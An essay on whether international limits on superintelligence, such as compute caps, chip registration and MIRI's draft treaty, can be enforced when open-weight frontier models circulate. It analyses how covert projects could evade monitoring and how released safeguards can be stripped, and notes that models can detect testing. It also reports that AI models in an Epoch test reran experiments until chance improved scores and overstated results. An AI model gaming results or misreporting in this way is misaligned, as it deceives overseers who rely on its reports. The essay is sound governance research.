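# Can international limits on superintelligence be enforced if frontier models are released openly?

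## What a limit on superintelligence would restrict, and what open release means

Superintelligence means artificial intelligence substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. It does not exist yet, but it is the stated goal of many leading AI companies. Some researchers and politicians want an international ban on building it, or at least a pause in work towards it. Companies, most prominently in China, are publishing increasingly capable AI models that anyone can download, run and alter, and nobody can recall a model once it is published. A government may well want both the commercial and scientific benefits of open release and a limit that stops anyone from building a system beyond human control. Whether it can have both depends on what the limit would restrict and what a developer gives up by publishing a model.

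### The limits on offer

The simplest proposal is a ban that lasts until certain conditions hold. The best-known example is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, released in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies. Its signatories want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists have reached a broad consensus that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports going ahead. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) named among them the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex and Steve Bannon, and the number of signatories has since reached 71,390. The one-sentence demand does not specify who would judge the consensus, who would enforce the ban, or how anyone would tell that a project had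 come too close to superintelligence. It covers only development and does not mention the publication of weaker models.

Other proposals set a numerical limit on training instead of relying on the word "superintelligence". They measure the arithmetic used to train a model in FLOP (floating-point operations), each a single calculation such as a multiplication. More FLOP in training tends to mean a more capable model, so a treaty could pause or forbid training above some total. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed such drafts in *International Agreements on AI Safety* and found that their thresholds for regulation differ by up to a factor of ten thousand. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil propose 10²¹ FLOP, Tolga Bilge 10²³, Robert Trager and colleagues 10²⁴, and the campaign group PauseAI 10²⁵. Training above the threshold would not always be banned. Under Bilge's draft, only a joint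 international laboratory could train above 10²³ FLOP, and nobody could train above 2.5 × 10²⁵. Scholefield and colleagues would let developers continue above a threshold if they were audited, while a network of national AI safety institutes could order a pause.

These numbers are low by present standards. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group, has drafted its own treaty against superintelligence, and its *Summary* of that draft estimates that about 30 models had passed 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025, the first of them OpenAI's GPT-4. A threshold anywhere in the proposed range would therefore cover models that are nowhere near superintelligence, which is a drawback of basing the limit on something an inspector can measure.

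The third approach is to ban systems based on what they can do. In September 2026 US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. The bill defines superintelligence more broadly than usual. According to the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the definition covers systems that merely match human performance across a broad range of tasks, systems that someone could easily modify to do so, and systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill also lists six "superintelligence precursor characteristics", any one of which is enough for a ban. Examples in Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) include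 the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify its own functions.

The list may already cover models in use. Del Schlangen, in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), points out that the first trait is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. The sponsors say in their press release that today's models are automating such research. Schlangen opposes the bill, but the objection is hard to dismiss because it rests on the sponsors' words. The bill covers possession, funding and deployment as well as development. On a plain reading, an American who kept a downloaded copy of a listed model on a private machine would be breaking the law and could face up to 20 years in prison.

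The bill is not law. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered it unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Casar has since named a narrower ban, on AI that designs and builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. The bill would require the new department to work with the State Department towards international agreements to ban superintelligence. Casar said some in the technology industry object to a mandatory pause at home without such an agreement.

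No international limit of any of these kinds is in force. The closest thing to a first step came on 23 November 2026, when UN Secretary-General António Guterres, at the close of an AI safety summit in Barbados, asked states to begin discussions on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he asked them to develop it within a year. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) lists contents that include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent oversight of advanced models, but not a ban on superintelligence. In September, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), Guterres had warned that voluntary pauses would not solve the problem if they were "isolated, unverifiable and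 unevenly applied". Less than a week after that warning, President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and said that whoever wins superintelligence wins.

### How a model comes to exist

A modern AI model consists mostly of weights, billions of numbers that determine how it responds to an input. Before training, the weights are random and the model produces nonsense. The developer then has the model predict each next token (a word or fragment of a word) across trillions of tokens of text, and adjusts the weights slightly after every batch to improve the predictions. Models acquire most of their core knowledge in this first and most expensive stage.

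Post-training, the next stage, is further training of the existing model and usually costs far less than the original run. Developers use it to teach a model to follow instructions, work through long problems or refuse certain requests. Developers and anyone else who has the weights can repeat it at any time. Inference is running the finished model to get answers or actions. It does not change the weights, and a single answer costs almost nothing compared with the training run, although the total cost grows large for a model with millions of users.

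A rough calculation connects these stages to the treaty thresholds. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations for each weight and each token. A model with 200 billion weights that learns from 10 trillion tokens needs

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

which is just over PauseAI's line. At inference the same model needs only about two operations per weight for each token it produces, or some 4 × 10¹¹.

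FLOP measure an amount of computing work. Chips differ in how fast they do that work, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one H100, an Nvidia AI chip. MIRI puts one H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, and priced sixteen of them at very roughly $500,000 in 2025. An H100 can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations of the relevant kind per second. If a developer gets 40% of that in practice, sixteen chips would need about 60 years for the run above, while ten thousand would finish it in five weeks. Training on this scale therefore takes place in large data centres, and a cap on FLOP in practice limits what people may do with large collections of chips.

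The measure has known weaknesses. The link between computation and capability is only an empirical regularity, and better methods keep reducing the computation needed to reach a given capability, so a fixed threshold allows more capable models over time. Miotti and Wasil would have the parties to their treaty meet at least once a year to revise the threshold, while Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler suggest revisions as often as every couple of months. Researchers also disagree about whether a threshold should count only the first stage of training or also post-training and inference. That dispute matters a good deal for published models, because anyone who downloads one starts with the first stage already done.

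### Server access and open weights

A company can give the public access to a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, in two ways. It can keep the weights on servers it controls and answer requests from users, or it can publish the weights as files, which makes the model open-weight. Many people call such models "open source", but *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that the label usually overstates how open they are. The developer often withholds the training data and much of the code, so outsiders cannot rebuild the model from scratch. Withholding them hardly helps to enforce a limit on capabilities, because a person needs only the weights to run or change the model.

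*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes the controls a developer gives up when it releases a model's weights. A company that runs the model on its own servers receives every request, so it can monitor use and filter inputs and outputs. It can also check who its customers are and refuse some of them. A developer may publish safety filters alongside the weights, but users can switch them off. It may also attach a licence that forbids certain uses, but licences are weak protection. Özcan and colleagues cite the alleged use of Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which the licence explicitly prohibited.

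A developer can also replace or withdraw a model more effectively if it runs the model on its own servers. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it hosted itself, and outside testers then found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. OpenAI can publish a better version or stop offering the old one, but it has no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing the copies they already have.

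The recipient can also retrain the model freely, which server customers can do only in part, if at all. Further training can remove the developer's refusals or add harmful skills, and with enough data it can undo the safeguards of any model. Thousands of open-weight text models already circulate in versions altered to remove their safeguards. Users also find prompts that get around the safeguards of closed models, but a company that discovers such a prompt can respond to it.

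Open release has real benefits too. Outside researchers can examine an open-weight model directly, and the release of DeepSeek's R1 let independent teams do safety research on a model close to the frontier. Open release also spreads control over the technology beyond a handful of companies. But as of July 2025, Özcan and colleagues found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when these benefits justify the risks, so one company could freely publish, with minimal evaluation, a model of a kind that another considered too dangerous to release.

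### Why enforcement starts with chips

Most designs for enforcing a limit concentrate on hardware because, according to MIRI, software is much harder to monitor than nuclear weapons, while the chips that train AI pass through a few bottlenecks. Nvidia designs most of these chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Girish Sastry and colleagues, quoted by Scholefield and colleagues, call computing power "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". Inspectors can find a large data centre, a government can block a shipment of chips, and both can count the chips.

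Weights have none of these properties. A model with 120 billion weights, stored at half a byte each, takes up about 60 gigabytes and fits on an inexpensive memory stick. Copying it costs almost nothing and leaves the original in place, so the number of known copies is weak evidence of how many exist. The recipient still needs chips to run the model, and more to retrain it, but not the thousands used to train it originally. Publishing the weights therefore lets people use the result of a large training run without having the hardware that would be monitored under a treaty.

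### Two versions of the question

The weak version of the question is whether releasing today's models is compatible with a limit on much stronger ones. This version assumes a gap between the models companies release and the systems the limit forbids, and the answer depends on how much the released models would help someone secretly build a forbidden system. The size of the gap depends on the limit as well as on the models. It is wide under the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which concerns only systems that outperform everyone at nearly everything. Under the Sanders and Casar bill there may be no gap, if Schlangen is right that frontier models already show the traits the bill lists.

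The strong version of the question is whether a state can support such a limit while its companies keep releasing ever more capable models with no release ceiling. A release ceiling is a capability level above which companies must keep the weights to themselves. A government could answer the weak version well and still have no answer to the strong one, because an open-release policy with no ceiling covers models that nobody has yet built or tested.

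## Treaty designs and arguments: where released models weaken enforcement and where they do not

MIRI's draft treaty gives numbers for most of what a limit on superintelligence would have to control, so it is a good test of both versions of the question. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Either country could veto changes to the rules, and each would check compliance through its own intelligence services and a shared technical body. Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to adopt the text soon and offer it as a goal to build towards.

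### Limits on training, chips and research

The draft's central rule bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer must first give inspectors access to the code and data, may use only methods from an approved list, and needs written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector at the site. Smaller runs need no permission. The ceiling is deliberately low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and gpt-oss-120b about 5 × 10²⁴, so repeating either run would be illegal. Scher and colleagues would rather limit capabilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before it exists.

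Enforcing limits on training depends on inspectors knowing where the chips are. The treaty would require any group of chips with more computing power than sixteen H100s to be kept in a declared and monitored facility, and inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the data centre. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find sites of around 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about sites of 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. The treaty text gives governments 120 days to move every cluster above the limit into monitored facilities, but their timetable does not have sixteen-chip clusters registered until the second year.

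The draft also restricts research on making general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, on more efficient AI chips, and on training methods that spread a run across unmonitored sites. Without these restrictions, the draft's other limits would become less effective over time, because a given capability would take less computation to reach. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed falls by a factor of three each year.

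The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues caps post-training of existing models at 10²³ FLOP. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP, and the weights of many are public. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using those weights, but they think states can prevent large modifications. The draft forbids parties to publish prohibited research, but none of its fifteen articles mentions publishing weights. A developer could train a new model within the limits and release it, unless the American or the Chinese inspector withheld approval for the training run. Scher and colleagues do list working with China on standards for open-weight models, in the context of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, as a step governments could take now.

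### When a model is dangerous merely to run

All these rules apply to making models, so they suffice only while nobody has trained a model that could, just by being run, do catastrophic harm or much of the work of building superintelligence. Once such a model exists, Scher and colleagues write, states must control inference as well as training. Their draft does not attempt this, because it would require more invasive measures. Scher (2025) said in an August talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, that banning training while allowing inference works if nobody has trained a dangerous model, but that states would otherwise have to draw the line elsewhere.

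Open release matters most for limits on how models are used. If a company keeps a dangerous model on its own servers, a government can at least order the company to filter requests or shut the model down. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) points out that monitoring a model's inference requires knowing about all of it. The paper suggests securing the weights inside a particular data centre and watching that data centre closely. Nobody can do this for a model that people have already downloaded.

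Later studies suggest that verification is fairly promising for large projects and much less so for small ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check compliance: security features in the chips, devices that tap the network between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. Most of the technical methods still need substantial research. The paper covers only projects that use thousands of chips for months, and does not claim that these methods would catch someone running a frontier model on a small scale. The chip features and network taps might detect even small-scale use if every copy of the weights were encrypted so that only approved chips could read it, but a public release lets anyone download an unencrypted copy.

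Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists 28 ways to check a ban on research, from automated code review to sting operations. He considers secret data centres the hardest problem. At present a covert project needs chips and rare human experts, who may reveal it. Once models can do AI research themselves, the project needs only unmonitored chips and the weights of a capable enough model, which an open release would supply. Scher therefore treats limits on the spread of such models, including rules and norms about releasing weights, as a second line of defence after not building them. He also expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. If he is right, the condition the 2025 draft depends on will no longer hold when the treaty begins.

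### What sixteen chips can do

A violator could keep sixteen H100s outside monitored sites without breaking the rule on chips. At 10¹⁵ operations per second each and 50% use, they perform

16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 = 8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second,

or about 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP a year.

| Task | FLOP | Time on sixteen chips |
|---|---|---|
| Post-training that needs no permission | 10²² | two weeks |
| Post-training up to the draft's cap | 10²³ | five months |
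| Training a new model up to the draft's cap | 10²⁴ | four years |
| Repeating the training of gpt-oss-120b | 5 × 10²⁴ | twenty years |
| Matching a present-day 10²⁴ model after three years of threefold gains | 3.7 × 10²² | under two months |

Scher and colleagues arrive at half these times, because they assume a less precise number format in which the chips work twice as fast.

The limit on chips backs up the cap on new training well, since few violators will wait the four years needed to reach it. It does much less for the cap on post-training, which someone with a downloaded model could reach in five months on unmonitored chips. The draft also sets that cap per run, so an annex would have to settle whether successive runs on the same weights count together toward it.

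Better training methods would also weaken the treaty, even if no one released any models. If methods improve threefold a year for three years, sixteen chips could match today's 10²⁴ model from scratch in under two months. To preserve the original four-year delay, the treaty's limit would have to fall from sixteen H100s to about 0.6, the power of a few home computers. The ban on research has to prevent this progress, because a ban on open release would not. A release removes the wait for better methods. Someone with sixteen chips would need almost three years of such progress before they could train the equal of gpt-oss-120b within a year, but they can download the model itself in an afternoon.

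### The case for incompatibility

The argument that a state cannot support both open release and a limit has five premises:

1. A limit is enforceable only if other states have time to find and stop a violator before it completes a forbidden system.
2. Inspectors can find and watch large collections of chips, but not small ones.
3. Publishing a model permanently gives the product of a large collection of chips to people who have only a small one.
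4. That product shortens the work that remains before a forbidden system.
5. Without a release ceiling, published models will improve until the remaining work fits on chips that nobody is watching.

It follows that a state which allows release without a ceiling is undermining the limit it claims to support.

**Time to respond.** Premise 1 is sound for any treaty that relies on catching violators. Arms-control specialists use the term "breakout time" for how long a violator would need to get from what is permitted to what is dangerous. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed to keep the country at least a year away from having the material for a bomb. States could set an AI limit the same way, by estimating how long a skilled team would need to get from permitted models to dangerous ones. A model that is harmless in itself might then be prohibited because it would shorten that time too much.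 The estimate would be far rougher than for uranium, because each generation of models helps to build the next and progress may be fastest near the end. States that wanted one year of warning might have to aim for two or three.

**Small clusters.** Premise 2 also holds up, although whistleblowers and informants can expose a project that satellite images would not reveal. Baker and colleagues doubt that such methods would work against small-scale use of a frontier model, because so few people need to be involved.

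**Open models limit rollback.** Premise 3 limits how much governments can lengthen breakout time by destroying models. If governments conclude that existing models leave too little warning, they could order the handful of companies that hold the weights of the strongest closed models to destroy them. That would set everyone back, but only to the level of the best published model. Governments could then lengthen breakout time further only by slowing the next steps, which in practice means allowing people fewer chips and less research.

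Some advocates of a pause see this as a reason for stricter chip controls, not as an objection to any limit. MIRI similarly argues that countries that refuse to join its treaty would need large numbers of chips to train frontier models in a reasonable time, or to run the best existing ones at a competitive cost. So a government can consistently favour both open release and tight control of chips. But open release makes that control harder to enforce, because each more capable model released calls for a lower limit on unmonitored chips, and clusters are already hard to find with a limit of sixteen chips.

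A covert project also doesn't need to run a model at competitive cost, because it has nothing to sell. The 200-billion-weight model in the earlier example needs about 4 × 10¹¹ operations per token. Sixteen H100s running at a tenth of their peak speed could produce some 4,000 tokens a second, enough for 80 copies of the model writing 50 tokens a second each. If the model is a good researcher, those copies would amount to a respectable research group, though a company with a large data centre could run far more. This gap matters more as models come to need more computation for each answer, because a user with few chips then gets less out of the same weights.

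**Using a model and improving it.** Premise 4 is currently the argument's weakest premise. In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander recalls opposing OpenAI's original plan to be open. Critics at the time assumed that AI would consist of algorithms and that anyone who obtained one could become a frontier laboratory. Progress turned out to need enormous computing power, and people without it can take a released model and "use it but not improve upon it".

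The history of DeepSeek's models supports him. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-V3 took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and that R1, which DeepSeek made by further training the same base model, took about 4 × 10²⁴. Both figures are rounded, but the difference suggests that the further training used several times the draft's cap on post-training and would have taken years on sixteen chips. Removing a model's refusals takes much less compute and doesn't bring anyone closer to superintelligence.

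A project could also try to improve a model through better methods. Scher cites a study by Peter Barnett, which found that about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight H100s to develop. A project could do that kind of work within the draft's limit on unmonitored chips. It would still struggle to confirm the results, because many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones. The extent to which limited computing power holds back frontier research is not publicly known. Human researchers on small clusters face that obstacle with or without a released model, but releasing a model would matter more if it could do the research itself. Alexander's point therefore holds for a model that is only a useful tool, and weakens as released models become competent researchers.

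Alexander also advises against fighting for a ban on open weights now. He thinks governments will act after the first serious hack or attack involving an open model, and that frontier AI companies will have about six months to prepare for whatever open models can do next. This is reasonable for crime but does not carry over to a limit on superintelligence, and he says himself that a hostile superintelligence would try to give no warning. The six months also depend on the leading companies continuing to advance. A limit would stop them, and their lead would disappear if the limit allowed others to catch up.

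**Releasing without a ceiling.** Premise 5 describes a policy that a state can change. Once a treaty like MIRI's took effect, its cap on training would limit new open models. Most of the damage from uncapped release would therefore come in the years before, when each published model raises the level of capability that no treaty can take away. A government that releases models freely now and promises to support a limit later is making that limit harder to enforce.

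Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, as Scher describes the bargain, most countries gave up nuclear weapons and in return could use nuclear power. This is a better precedent for access to AI through monitored servers, which MIRI's draft offers to countries that join, than for releasing weights. A state might still cite it to argue for publishing useful models and banning dangerous ones. However, civilian nuclear material stays where inspectors can check it, and the International Atomic Energy Agency watches it with some 1,400 cameras and more than 23,000 seals, while nobody can put a seal on a published model.

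A release ceiling deals with premise 5 directly. Özcan and colleagues propose tiers in which a developer may open a model only as far as it has demonstrated safety. National AI safety institutes would set the risk thresholds and testing methods, since formal international standards take too long. A ceiling is easier to monitor than the rest of a treaty because violations are public. Inspectors can learn that a company has posted its weights without access to a secret site, though by then they can no longer reverse the violation.

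Openness would help inspectors in other ways too. Much of the difficulty in international verification is testing a model without stealing it, and open weights remove that problem. Inspectors could also compare successive public releases, and an unexplained jump in ability could point to forbidden research. But as Baker and colleagues note, examining public products reveals nothing about the systems a state keeps to itself, which are the ones rivals would worry about.

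It is harder to decide whether a given model is above or below the ceiling. Scher notes that nobody can currently establish an upper bound on what a model can do, and that models can increasingly detect when they are being tested. A model's abilities also improve after release, because users find better prompts and train it further. A test on the day of publication measures the least that people will get out of the weights, so the ceiling would have to be well below the level that states fear.

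## What the measurements show: the open-model lag, hidden computing power and recall

Whoever sets a release ceiling needs to know how close published models already come to the best closed ones.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 scored about 126 on it in March 2023 and GPT-5.5 about 158 in April 2026. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model then available and looked for the last date on which no model of any kind was significantly better. The lag between that date and the day in question averaged four months, or 8 points on the index. In an earlier study, which ran from January 2023 to October 2025, Epoch AI found an average lag of three months.

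Estimates of the lag differ partly because they define catching up differently. Epoch AI uses a lenient test, counting an open model as level with an older closed one if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of resampled versions of the data. If the open model had to score higher outright, the average lag would be six months. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scored 151.6, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. The uncertainty around each score spans about eleven points, so one could reasonably call the two level or say that Kimi was still behind.

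The measured lag also depends on which tests are used. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) includes unpublished problems in its tests, so developers cannot have trained their models on them. In April 2026 CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier, the longest of the recent estimates. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well as GPT-5.2, released the previous December. GLM-5.2 scored 91% on a public set of graduate-level science questions, the same as the closed model Claude Opus 4.8. But on CAISI's private software test it scored 42%, against 61% for Opus 4.8 and 78% for GPT-5.5. Epoch AI accepts that open models tend to do worse on private tests and that its own estimate of the lag may therefore be too low.

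The lag also varies with the skill and the model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found GLM-5.2 four months behind on short hacking tasks and seven months behind on longer ones. In October, Barry reached a similar result for GLM-5.2's successor in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. In the newest count, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind on 3 December.

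By these figures, if a limit were agreed in December 2026, anyone could already download a model roughly equal to a closed model from sometime between April and early September. Ordering companies to destroy their strongest closed models would undo three to eight months of progress, plus any further progress in unreleased models. That is probably less than the year of warning a treaty modelled on the Iran deal would aim for. However, a covert project with few chips would take longer than the leading companies to make the same progress.

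The lag gives governments some advance notice. In April 2026, AISI recorded some of its largest jumps in hacking ability in two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On the estimates above, open models with comparable ability would become available between July and December. A government that wanted to limit open releases to models below that level had three to eight months to act, which is short for passing a law and especially for negotiating a treaty.

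### How much computing power could stay hidden

A violator who wants to improve substantially on a downloaded model needs chips that inspectors do not know about. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) examined how well the proposed controls work as clusters get smaller. They expect governments to be able to track new chips and to control the chips at monitored sites, if necessary by cutting the power. The controls are most likely to fail at finding chips that someone has already hidden.

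One estimate is that a site becomes hard to hide at roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw about 10 megawatts. Such a site fits in a building of 2,000 square metres but needs an array of cooling towers. Only 3% of American commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so the site stands out in satellite images. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or a supermarket. At 100, the hardware fits in a 12-metre container and uses no more electricity than millions of ordinary businesses each do.

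The figure of 10,000 is based on a single study, in which an automated classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But the figure assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Ownership data give a rough upper bound on the number of hidden chips. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, and Koopmanschap and Barten think further work would leave around a million unaccounted for.

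Scher and Thiergart were less optimistic about detection. They thought a state could probably hide clusters of 5,000 chips, and two such clusters would make up the same 10,000. The amount of work chips do per watt also grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. If that continues, a 10-megawatt site will have the computing power of about 26,000 H100s in two years.

Even 10,000 would be enough for a large training run. At 10¹⁵ operations per second per chip and 50% use, they perform

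10⁴ × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 = 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second,

and reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 2 × 10⁷ seconds, or about eight months. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5, which it labels speculative, is 6.6 × 10²⁵.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP (MIRI's ban) | Time to 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP (GPT-5) | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 23 days | four years | six years |
| 10,000 | two days | five months | eight months |
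| 100,000 | six hours | 15 days | 23 days |

A site at the limit of satellite detection would thus exceed MIRI's threshold in a little over two days. Two of the treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed ban training only above 10²⁷ FLOP, a level the same site would need more than six years to reach. The higher threshold is much easier to enforce, but it permits much stronger models.

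A violator could do all this without any open release, but a released model gives it something to run or build on from the first day. With 10,000 chips, it could run 50,000 copies of a 200-billion-weight model, on the assumptions used earlier for sixteen chips.

MIRI has since tightened its rule on clusters to deal with secret networks of small sites. The version in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) also requires owners to register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory on its AI chips, the amount on sixteen H100s. To find secret networks, MIRI relies on the initial registration of existing chips, on whistleblowers among the many technicians such a network would need, and on inspections made at random or when there is suspicion. MIRI thinks a network is highly unlikely to escape all of these. The initial registration is less reassuring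 if a million chips have no known owner.

The memory limit also affects who can run the largest open models unobserved. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion weights (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). At half a byte each, they take up 1,500 gigabytes, more than an unregistered cluster could hold on its chips. But Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to fit on consumer hardware match the frontier within a year.

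### Whether the computing power needed is falling faster

Epoch AI's data allow a rough check of Scher and colleagues' assumption that computing needs fall threefold each year. GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train and scored 126 on the index. DeepSeek-V3, released 21 months later, scored 133 with 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a sixth as much. This implies that computing needs fell by a factor of at least 2.8 a year. Two models are limited evidence, and a later developer can learn from the outputs of earlier models, but the threefold assumption looks reasonable.

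Newer data may point to faster progress. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). This loss measures how badly a model, after the first stage of training, predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed these figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

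The steep fall in loss does not show that computing needs are falling seven times faster, because larger training runs also lower the loss and the curve does not separate their effect from that of better methods. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong commenter gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research and a backlog of computing power at once. If so, the steep fall partly reflects OpenAI catching up and may not last. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR has noted that the Epoch Capabilities Index shows no such break in trend. METR tentatively attributes the discrepancy to differences in how well models use additional output.

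Loss also does not measure what happens after pretraining. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that it does not reflect reinforcement learning, a form of post-training in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. That gap is nearly as large as the one between GPT-4 and GPT-5. This complicates a treaty, because anyone who downloads a model's weights can still do post-training.

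Computing needs could fall faster still if existing models speed up AI research. The strongest evidence that they do is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI probably accounts for most of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot check this well, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that AI's share of the acceleration drops below half after accounting for growth in Anthropic's computing power for research.

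Epoch AI found much less ability when models worked alone. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which two closed models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had to invent a post-training method to match one that human researchers had recently published. Neither model had seen the human method or had internet access, and each received 3,000 hours of chip time. After an adjustment for slower training, Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older techniques. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups overstated the results. Newer models that probably knew the human method from their training data still failed to match it.

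The two findings are compatible. METR studied AI that helps expert staff at a company with vast computing power, while Owen and Bye tested whether AI could replace such staff on one research problem. A covert project would be somewhere in between, with some experts and few chips. Tadepalli uses a simple model, due to Ryan Greenblatt, that gives a sense of its position:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45.

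With the same staff and a hundredth of the computing power, a project would progress about eight times more slowly. To keep pace, it would need 43 times as much research labour, which downloaded models could supply if they were good enough. These figures depend on exponents chosen for the model, so they are only illustrative.

Such a project would have had enough chip time to run Owen and Bye's experiment, since sixteen chips provide 3,000 hours in eight days. The obstacle was that the models were not competent enough. Published models are for now somewhat weaker than the closed ones in the test, but the lag estimates suggest that if a closed model could pass it, a downloadable model would match that one within three to eight months.

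### What a government can take back

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, both closed, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The order could work because a single company controlled access to both models. This is only one case, and it doesn't show whether a recall would work after someone had stolen a model's weights.

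A comparable order could not retrieve published weights such as those of GLM-5.2, which CAISI downloaded and tested on its own cloud servers. People can also remove the safeguards on a released model, as Casper and colleagues explain.

A government could still order download sites to delete the files and cloud companies to stop running the model. For a model with 3 trillion weights, which few people can run at home, these orders might end most ordinary use in that country. They would do little against a covert project, which needs only one copy and could have downloaded it on the day of release. In June the US government could stop access first and settle its concerns afterwards, but with an open-weight model it would have to settle them before the developer published the weights.

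## China as the test case: what it has said and done

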